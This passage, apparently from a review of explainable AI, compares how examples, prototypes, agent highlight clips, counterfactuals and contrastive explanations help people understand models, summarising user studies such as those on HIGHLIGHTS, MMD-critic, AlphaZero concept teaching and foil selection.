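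Reference images therefore added about 7 points to people's scores in the patch task, compared with 30 to 40 in the earlier one. The task itself may explain part of the drop. A square of fixed size may not fit the relevant detail, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the feature. But someone who knew what a feature responded to should usually score much higher than 67%. It seems that people can use top examples to recognise more inputs of the same kind without learning which part of them activates the feature. Synthetic images had no clear advantage even in this task, although the main argument for them was that they isolate what causes the activation.

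Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the 2020 comparison online with some of the original features, and photographs again did better. Neither study included a group that read a sentence about the feature. Gu and colleagues did compare images with sentences, but they used an AI judge instead of people.

Borowski and colleagues also observed that easy features tended to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images. For harder features, the researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and could not say how the participants had done it. This bears on whether examples can convey concepts without names.

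### Typical and atypical cases for a class

The photographs that a model scores highest for "hawk" might all be close-ups of perched birds, which wouldn't show the full range of photographs it labels "hawk". A set of prototypes should represent the whole collection. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone are rarely enough, and that people also need "criticisms", cases that the prototypes fail to represent.

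Their method, MMD-critic, needs a similarity score $k(x,y)$ for every pair of inputs. For photographs, the score can come from comparing a network's internal representations of them. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a talk with the same title, sets out the calculation. For a set $S$ of prototypes from a collection of $n$ inputs, the method computes

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

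The score rises when the prototypes resemble the collection as a whole, and falls when they resemble one another. The software adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the input that raises $J$ the most. It then checks how well the prototypes represent each remaining input $x$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

If $f(x)$ is far from zero in either direction, the prototypes misrepresent how common inputs like $x$ are. The method chooses criticisms from these inputs, using an extra term to favour variety.

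Suppose a model labels four photographs "hawk". A, B and C show birds, and D shows a hawk-shaped kite. A has a similarity of 0.8 to both B and C, B and C have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and D has a similarity of 0.1 to each bird. Every photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself. As a single prototype, A scores 0.35, B and C score 0.25 each, and D scores −0.35, so the method chooses A. The value of $f$ is then −0.175 for B and C and 0.225 for D, so the method chooses the kite as the criticism. A viewer who saw only A would not learn that the model also labels the kite "hawk".

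Kim and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which people assigned a new animal photograph to one of six related groups, such as different kinds of fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random photographs, and 56% with the full set of at least 100 photographs per group. They took longest with the full set, at 1.86 minutes per question, and were quickest with prototypes alone, at 1.04 minutes.

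The results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than a hundred, but this is very uncertain. Jitkrittum pointed out that the study had only four participants. Their scores varied too much to show whether prototypes with criticisms worked better than prototypes alone. They were also learning animal categories, whereas participants in Hase and Bansal's tests, where prototypes had mixed results, were predicting a model's behaviour.

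### Key moments from an agent's play

A recording of an agent at work contains long stretches in which nothing much depends on what the agent does. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a method for finding the moments that matter. It relies on the agent's action values, which are estimates of how much reward the agent will go on to collect if it takes each available action now. For a state $s$, meaning the situation at one moment, the method calculates the gap between the best and worst values:

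$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent has three possible moves with values of 10, 9 and 9. The gap between the best and worst values is 1, so the agent will do about equally well whichever move it makes. In another state the values are 10, 2 and −5. The gap is 15, and a mistake would leave the agent much worse off, so this is the state that viewers see. The best move is worth 10 in both states, so a rule based on the best value alone would rank them equally.

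Amir and Amir applied the method to agents playing a version of *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Their software ran 50 games and kept a running list of the five states with the largest gaps so far. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, including the 10 that followed the listed state, and the software left a break between clips so that they would not overlap.

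The five largest gaps may all come from similar moments, such as narrow escapes from a ghost. The researchers therefore made a version that selects more varied moments, called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and keeps whichever has the larger gap. A less critical moment of a different kind can then stay on the list.

In the first experiment, 40 online participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for choosing the better player. The pairs came from three agents with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, but the clips did not show the score. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were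 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. These opening clips misled people because the strongest agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some viewers expected it to lose.

The advantage over random clips was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents in that experiment. Results were stronger in a second experiment with 48 people, where the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the varied version. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Many participants mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker of the two.

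The gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses depends on the worst available action, even if the agent would never take it. Action values of 10, 10 and −20 give a gap of 30, although the agent has two equally good moves and would not choose the bad one. Badly trained agents also have inaccurate action values, so the method may miss the situations in which a person would want to see them.

The participants also learned a limited amount. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best, and that early studies mainly tested whether viewers could judge how good an agent was. People can pick the better of two players without knowing what either would do next. Testing whether they know that would require stopping the game and asking them to predict the next move.

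### Clips compared with a written summary

A written summary can state a pattern that viewers of clips would have to work out for themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared written summaries with clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The agents had to find a key and open a door on a grid. Software turned everything an agent observed and did over 50 games into sentences, which the language model GPT-4 Turbo then summarised.

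The researchers analysed results from 192 people. Each person first watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated two summaries, one in text and one made of clips. Of the participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants then saw either text or clips and matched each summary to one of three new videos of agents at work. One agent was efficient, one could see only a small area around it, and one acted at random. Participants did better than chance with both formats, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any of the three agents. Text did make people more confident about the agent with the limited view.

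The study doesn't show that the formats are equally good. Roughly 96 people saw each format and gave one answer per agent, so a difference of less than 20 points could easily have gone undetected. The answer options were videos, which may have favoured the clips because viewers could match the footage directly. But the text included patterns and typical game lengths that nobody could learn from a few short clips.

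Text can also contain kinds of mistakes that genuine footage cannot. Six graduate students who worked on such agents checked the written summaries against videos and agreed with most of the points. But none of the three students who reviewed one agent agreed with a claim in its summary that the agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares. One participant in the main study liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at odd moments. However, the language model had seen only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess.

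### Teaching new chess concepts with puzzles

Examples may have a stronger advantage when no good description exists. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint October 2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without copying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

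The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred from a position with a worse line that its search had also considered. If a concept motivated the preferred line, activity in that direction should be at least as high there at every step. They therefore looked for the direction $v$ that solves

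$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ steps into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in the worse one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most entries at zero. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which reduced the chance of picking up noise or a mixture of concepts. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

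Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only directions that another AI could learn. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, kept a direction only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from network activity on AlphaZero's own games than from activity on games by human grandmasters. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

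This produced a set of directions without descriptions. Schut and colleagues argue that describing a concept in ordinary language would make it resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept might need a new word. The closest they came to naming one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". Chess players already learn from sets of puzzles on a common theme, and using puzzles avoided the risk of teaching from a faulty description. For each concept, the researchers chose positions in which it motivated AlphaZero's plan, and treated AlphaZero's move as the solution.

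In one of these puzzles, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. In the first phase, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated.

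| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last row of the table is slightly inconsistent. A rise from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is 9 percentage points, but the published rise is 6, which would match 7 of 16. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases, but each score in the table is based on only 12 to 16. Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards.

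Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

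No group learned the concepts from words, so the study can't show that puzzles taught them better than an explanation would have. It also had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without the teaching. The grandmasters may have improved because the first puzzles and their solutions encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They did run a control with the AI student, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with strong human players would show whether the particular concept matters to them too.

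The study fits the idea that people can use a concept without having a word for it. One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that the researchers could describe only tentatively. They admitted that it was not immediately clear what two of its puzzles had in common.

### How examples mislead

Examples that share one property usually share others by accident. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to dogs' eyes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a viewer who saw all the top photographs still might not know whether the feature responds to the eyes or the whole face. Adding more top photographs won't help if they all contain both. The designer needs inputs that separate the two, such as edited photographs or suitable photographs that produce low activity.

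Top examples can also be unlike most of the inputs that activate a feature. If a feature is noticeably active on 1,000 photographs and the designer shows the top nine, viewers see fewer than 1% of the relevant cases. All nine might show white tails while hundreds of weaker cases show snow. Borowski and colleagues mention the danger of missing whatever produces, say, 70% of the maximum response. A designer can sample from several levels of activity and label each example with its level. Tests with users should also include mid-level cases, because a test of only extreme cases would not reveal the problem.

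Similarly, someone who watches an agent make five narrow escapes may think it is always in danger. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give too much weight to a single event. Amir and Amir also found that people's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In their first experiment, people were better at telling the middle agent from the best one with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but no more confident. They attribute this to viewers not knowing what a short summary has left out.

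Viewers may generalise in different ways, even from representative examples. If a delivery robot turns left at a crossroads, one viewer may conclude that it turns left at similar crossroads. Another may conclude that its destination is on the left, and expect it to turn right when approaching from the opposite direction. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) found that people may generalise differently in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit the way they generalise sometimes improved their predictions. Admoni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's understanding of an agent depended heavily on which examples they saw.

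Before relying on a set of examples, a designer can test whether people's predictions depend on which examples happened to come up. She can apply the same selection rule to two separate batches of data, show each set to a different group, and ask both groups to predict the same new cases. If people in different groups disagree much more than people in the same group, the predictions do depend on the examples, and she should show more of them or state the rule in words.

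## Building contrasts between cases and between outcomes

Comparisons can settle what a set of similar examples leaves unclear. People often confuse two kinds of explanation that use them. A counterfactual explanation changes the input until the model's output changes, as in "if this bird had narrower wings, the model would have labelled it a falcon". A contrastive explanation compares the model's output with one it rejected, called the foil, for the same input. In "the model chose hawk over falcon because the wings are broad", the foil is falcon.

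Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that the two kinds of contrast are hard to distinguish when a model has only two outputs. A bank's model can only approve or refuse a loan, so "why refuse and not approve?" has nearly the same answer as "what would have led to approval?" With hundreds of possible labels, the two questions can have different answers. Broad wings may explain why the model chose hawk over falcon, but not why it chose hawk over eagle, because eagles have broad wings too.

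### The nearest input with a different output

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) traces counterfactual explanations to Martens and Provost in 2014, and credits Wachter and colleagues with popularising them in 2017. *Monetizing Explainable AI* quotes Wachter's description of them as the "nearest possible world" in which the person gets the outcome she wants. Software that looks for one has to solve

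$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\, d(x,x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the actual input, and $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are.

For a text classifier, the nearest input with a different label may differ by one word. *iFlip* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels "The movie was boring" negative and "The movie was great" positive. The changed text doesn't have to be something a person would write. In another example, a news classifier changes the label of a sentence about a company's "lower profits this quarter" from Business to Sports when someone inserts "sports" before "quarter", which shows that one word can outweigh the rest.

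The definition leaves the designer to choose $d$, and this choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose a bank's model computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} - 4$$

with income in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves a loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 4 and 2 missed payments scores 8 − 6 − 4 = −2, so the model refuses her. With an income of 5 she would score 0, and with one fewer missed payment she would score 1. Either change would win approval. The designer could therefore tell her that she earns too little or that she has missed too many payments, and both explanations would be true.

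Each change alters one number by one unit, so a simple count of units treats them as equally near. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead, the same rise in income becomes 10 units, and the software picks the change in missed payments. If the software divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that number, and incomes differ more than missed payments do, it picks the change in income. The model's decisions are the same in every case.

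A list of contributions to the score would give the applicant different information from a counterfactual. Income adds 8 points and missed payments subtract 6, so only the missed payments count against her. A counterfactual could still recommend a higher income, even though income already counts in her favour. *Monetizing Explainable AI* describes this as the difference between explaining a decision and explaining a score.

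One counterfactual also gives little information about other applicants. Someone who learns that an income of 5 would have been enough might expect the model to approve anyone with that income, but a person with three missed payments would need 6.5. The designer could instead give ranges, which for this small model would nearly amount to the rule: any income from 5 upwards with two missed payments, from 3.5 with one, or from 2 with none.

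The purpose of the explanation also affects which changes make sense. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, though she may be able to wait until it drops off her record. Researchers use "recourse" to mean changes a person could make to get a better outcome. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates recourse from counterfactuals that only explain a decision, which may change fixed attributes such as race or gender. An auditor would want to see these explanatory counterfactuals, because if changing only an applicant's gender reverses the decision, that is direct evidence of discrimination.

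Even among possible changes, people often don't prefer the nearest one. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. They then built a model of how users weigh the effort of each change that predicted people's preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

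### What people learn about a model from counterfactuals

In Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment, showing people step-by-step edits to an input that led to the opposite prediction did not clearly help them predict a model's output. Two later studies compared counterfactuals with other ways of presenting a model's behaviour.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people discover a model's biases. They invented two cartoon animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ only in the position of their legs. They biased the training images so that Stretchies were more often red and had rounder blocks. Because software generated the images, they could change one property at a time and measure its effect on the trained model. Changing the legs reversed the prediction in 41.7% of images, changing the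 colour in 7.1%, and changing the block shape in 3.9%.

The researchers produced the counterfactuals with a network that can run backwards. Run forwards, it turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, which a set of weights $w$ turns into a score for one animal over the other. Adding a multiple of $w$ to $z$ raises the score by a known amount, and running the network backwards turns the new list into an image. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually as the model's score moved from Peeky to Stretchy.

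Each of the study's 240 participants saw one type of explanation, then rated which properties mattered to the model. One group saw the counterfactual rows. Another saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted into five columns by how confident the model was in each animal. The two groups did about equally well, although the counterfactual group identified some properties more accurately. The grid left room for improvement, since participants in an earlier study had struggled to find both biases with it. A third group saw images with highlighted regions that matched patterns in the network's activity, and did worse than the grid group.

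A designer can make such a grid for any classifier by sorting its inputs, without building an image generator. Viewers can also draw a contrast by comparing the columns at either end. The study therefore suggests that sorting real cases by the model's output gives people much of what synthetic counterfactuals would.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals that give a range for each value. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI model. They received no explanation, scores for the importance of each factor, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. In the first part, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation, then guessed the true price. People who saw ranges made smaller errors than people with no explanation. The differences from no explanation were not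 statistically significant for single-value counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or importance scores.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between types of explanation, though they conclude that ranges are superior. The first part measured how well people estimated house prices rather than how well they understood the model. Since the AI was usually more accurate than the participants, someone could do better just by staying close to its estimate. In the last part, people who had seen ranges were indeed more likely to let the AI make the estimate for them, but that difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

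The second part did test simulatability, by asking participants to predict the AI's estimate from only the facts about a house. No explanation improved those predictions. Participants seem to have used the ranges to interpret estimates they were shown, without learning to predict new ones.

### Using a counterfactual to change a decision

Counterfactuals can also help a person get a different result next time. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found that people's interest in them depends on the result. In two studies, with 216 and 960 respondents, people chose between counterfactuals and ranked lists of factors on behalf of a fictional customer. They preferred ranked lists when the customer had seen a targeted advertisement or been granted a loan, but had no clear preference when the bank had refused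 the loan. This is understandable, since a customer who has just received a loan has little use for knowing what would have led the bank to refuse it.

A counterfactual explanation may add nothing when nobody can change the relevant conditions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual explanations with ordinary causal ones in six smart-home scenes. In one scene, every relevant condition was fixed, and the two explanations differed only in wording.

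A counterfactual can also recommend a change that a person can't make. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes a loan applicant who learns that the bank would approve her if she earned $10,000 more. The software that chose this change has no information about her childcare, which might prevent her from working more shifts. The explanation also doesn't mention that using less of her credit limit might get her approved instead.

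Upadhyay and colleagues tested this problem in three experiments. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. A rejection letter explained the decision with either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the factors that affected the decision most. Participants could also see the course timetable, which the software had not taken into account.

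About as many applications succeeded with reason codes (lists of factors) as with counterfactuals. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, counterfactuals led to later acceptances. Participants' comments suggest this was because most of those given counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those given reason codes more often considered speed as well. Offering two counterfactuals instead of one produced more acceptances than reason codes did, but the acceptances still came later when the courses were slow to complete. Adding the relative size of each factor to the reason codes did not help.

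Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, so a designer who relied on preferences would have rejected them, even though they worked best when the software lacked relevant information. In the loan example, the designer could give the applicant both routes to approval and list the factors that affected her score, so that she could look for a third route.

### Turning a feature down and up

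Researchers can also build contrasts for a feature inside a network. Gu and colleagues found pairs of features that activate in nearly the same places on nearly the same photographs but respond to different properties. One might respond to whether a bird has a certain pattern and the other to how dense the pattern is. Top examples can't distinguish these two features, so Gu and colleagues change the activity of one and see what happens to the image.

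The vision model divides a photograph into small squares, called patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. For patch $p$, the method changes the list $h_p$ to

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is the activity of feature $k$ in that patch and $w_k$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. The software changes only the patches that hold most of the feature's activity, and a second network turns the result back into a picture. A viewer can then compare a version with less of the feature and a version with more. In one case, strengthening a feature made the white strip on a duck's face more prominent. These pictures are not strictly counterfactuals, because the model's final output may stay the same, but they use the same idea of changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

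Gu and colleagues tested the explanations with an AI judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, and no human participants. The judge received an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and had to choose the one that activated the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. The test used 1,000 features for each combination of photograph collection and vision model, with five pairs of photographs per feature. To make the choice difficult, the two photographs in a pair had to resemble each other more than 99% of random pairs do, while one activated the feature at least six times as strongly as the other.

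| What the judge saw | NABirds (birds) | ImageNet (objects and animals) |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, written from the top examples | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples, with the feature turned down and up | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Top and bottom examples, with the feature turned down and up | 74.8% | 76.2% |

These results are for the vision model DINOv3. Bottom examples, the photographs that activate a feature least, made the biggest difference on birds, raising accuracy by 6.7 points. Adding the altered pictures to those raised it by another 1.8 points. Designers would do well to add bottom examples first, since doing so only requires sorting photographs they already have.

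The altered pictures improved on top and bottom examples in seven of the eight combinations of photographs and vision models. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. When the judge had only top examples, adding the altered pictures lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broad categories make the right photograph easier to identify, which could explain a small gain but not a loss. ImageNet also had the smallest gap between words and pictures, with top examples beating the sentence by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 on birds. This fits the idea that pictures help most with fine distinctions and matter less where an everyday word is enough.

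Not all of the rise on birds, from 62.8% to 74.8%, can be attributed to using pictures instead of words, because the writer of the sentence had seen only the top examples. In a fairer test on 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues gave the writer each set of images in turn and compared the resulting sentence with the images themselves.

| Evidence | Sentence written from it | Images themselves | Images' lead |
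|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 62.9% | 63.4% | 0.5 points |
| Top examples, with the feature turned down and up | 64.7% | 65.4% | 0.7 points |
| Top and bottom examples | 67.3% | 69.4% | 2.1 points |
| All of these | 67.1% | 72.9% | 5.8 points |

Sentences and images performed almost equally well when both came from the top examples. Adding bottom examples improved the sentences by 4.4 points and the images by 6, so sentences captured much of the benefit of a contrast. The images were clearly better only with all the evidence.

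The limit on length probably held the text back. The instructions required "exactly one standalone, concise sentence", however much evidence the writer had seen. One sentence can mention "bright white outer tail feathers", but it has little room to add that cream tails count less or that the bird's pose is irrelevant. When the writer saw the altered pictures as well as the top and bottom examples, it had more to describe in the same space, and the score fell from 67.3% to 67.1%. Gu and colleagues also point to the limited capacity of a sentence. They did not test a paragraph, so the 5.8-point lead shows only that pictures did better than one short sentence.

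The smaller leads may also be due to chance, because the 1,000 pairs of photographs in this test are too few to establish a difference of one or two points. Top examples scored 63.4% here but 70.6% in another test with 200 bird features, so results can vary a good deal between samples of features.

The altered pictures also may not represent the feature well. Gu and colleagues fed them back into the vision model to check whether the feature had changed as intended. For features of single patches, the kind in both tables, it moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time, so a viewer might learn something false from a picture that looks clear. The full explanation may also take a lot of effort to use, because each example contains five images to compare. A trial with people could start with top and bottom examples, then test whether the altered pictures help enough to justify the extra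 effort.

### Explaining one word against another

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of possibilities, so "why this word?" can have many answers. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Common methods for scoring the input words often pick out the last one, "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit after it. If we ask why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the important word is "dog", and if the alternative is "walking", the important word is "stop".

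Yin and Neubig adapted three scoring methods to take account of the foil. The easiest to follow erases one input word at a time. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the score that the model gives to a next word $y$, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without word $i$, the contrastive score is

$$S_i=\big[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the word the model chose, called the target, and $y_f$ is the foil. The first bracket gives the loss to the target when the input word disappears, and the second gives the loss to the foil.

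Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the scores of both "barking" and "crying" by 5, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and leaves "crying" unchanged. A method that measures only the effect on "barking" ranks "from" above "dog". The contrastive method subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", so "from" gets 0 because it supports both words equally, and "dog" gets 3. The other two methods estimate the same kind of difference from the model's gradients, which measure how its scores respond to tiny changes in the input. This takes less computing than rerunning the model for every erased word.

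To see whether this helps people, Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. Each worked through ten pairs of easily confused words, with 40 sentences per pair, giving 4,000 predictions. For each sentence, the students predicted which of the two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. GPT-2 was right half the time, so always choosing the correct word would have matched its choice only half the time.

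| Explanation | All predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% |
| Gradient method | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% |
| Gradient method, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% |

Contrastive explanations scored about 1.5 points higher than ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig report that this difference is statistically significant, which is surprising for a study this small. Each row represents about 800 predictions, so the margin of error on a difference between two rows would be nearly 5 points even if the predictions were independent. They were not independent, because each student saw the same kind of explanation for 40 consecutive sentences. The results lean towards contrastive explanations, but a larger trial would have to confirm the advantage.

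The students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong, whatever they were shown. They seem mostly to have chosen the word they would have used themselves. The explanations they saw were also of GPT-2's actual choice, so a highlighted "dog" could reveal that it had chosen "barking".

The students did rate contrastive erasure scores useful more often than ordinary erasure scores (65% compared with 46%). Unlike the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment, these ratings were related to performance. With contrastive erasure, students were right 71% of the time when they called the explanation useful and 54% when they did not. But they gave the rating after choosing an answer, so some may have been reporting how confident they felt.

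Yin and Neubig had to pick the foils for this study, and an ordinary user would have thousands to choose from. They found that the same evidence rules out many foils. When the target was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group, because the model used similar parts of the sentence to reject all of them. A designer could show one contrast from each group instead of listing every possible word.

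### Choosing the foil

People rarely say which foil they have in mind. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how people work out the intended foil.

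In one study, 200 people read 15 short scenarios. For example, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group chose the foil, meaning the alternative the questioner had in mind, from three options, such as turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged which option could happen next, which was closest to what did happen, or which could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

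Many systems use the closest alternative, such as the model's second choice, as the foil because it is easy to compute. Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest that this will sometimes answer a question the user did not ask, although their scenarios involved everyday events, not AI decisions. Leaving the choice to a language model is also risky. GPT-5.2 picked people's most common foil in 10 of the 15 scenarios and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, but two much smaller models did so in only 5 and 6.

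*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also stresses that the foil should match what the user expected. It tested explanations of agents whose programs represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and people who read them reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the agent was behaving correctly than people who got a full one. The study used two simple scenarios and relied on people's own assessment of their understanding.

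Buçinca and colleagues tested how the foil affects what people learn. Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI recommended pilates and compared it with resistance training, which it presented as the choice many people would make. According to the explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

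The researchers predicted the foil by training a second model on choices that ordinary people had made without help. To find the relevant differences, the software then computed

$$\Delta = w\circ g(x,y_{\text{fact}})-w\circ g(x,y_{\text{foil}})$$

where $g$ records how well an exercise $y$ suits person $x$ in intensity, goals and preferences, $w$ gives the weight of each, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive entries in $\Delta$ favour the AI's recommendation, negative ones favour the foil, and zeros can be left out. GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

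The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI. Another got a conventional explanation, which listed every reason for the recommendation without comparing it with an alternative. A third group saw the recommendation contrasted with the predicted foil, and a fourth saw it contrasted with a random one. The last group chose an exercise first, then saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with their own choice. Everyone answered five questions without help, 14 under their group's conditions, and then five more without help.

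| Group | Right answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | No advice given |
| Conventional explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned more than those who saw a conventional explanation, by a statistically significant 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so the study can't establish that predicting the foil was worth the effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative, whereas a random medical treatment might be absurd. A foil based on each person's own habits might also work better than one based on the average person.

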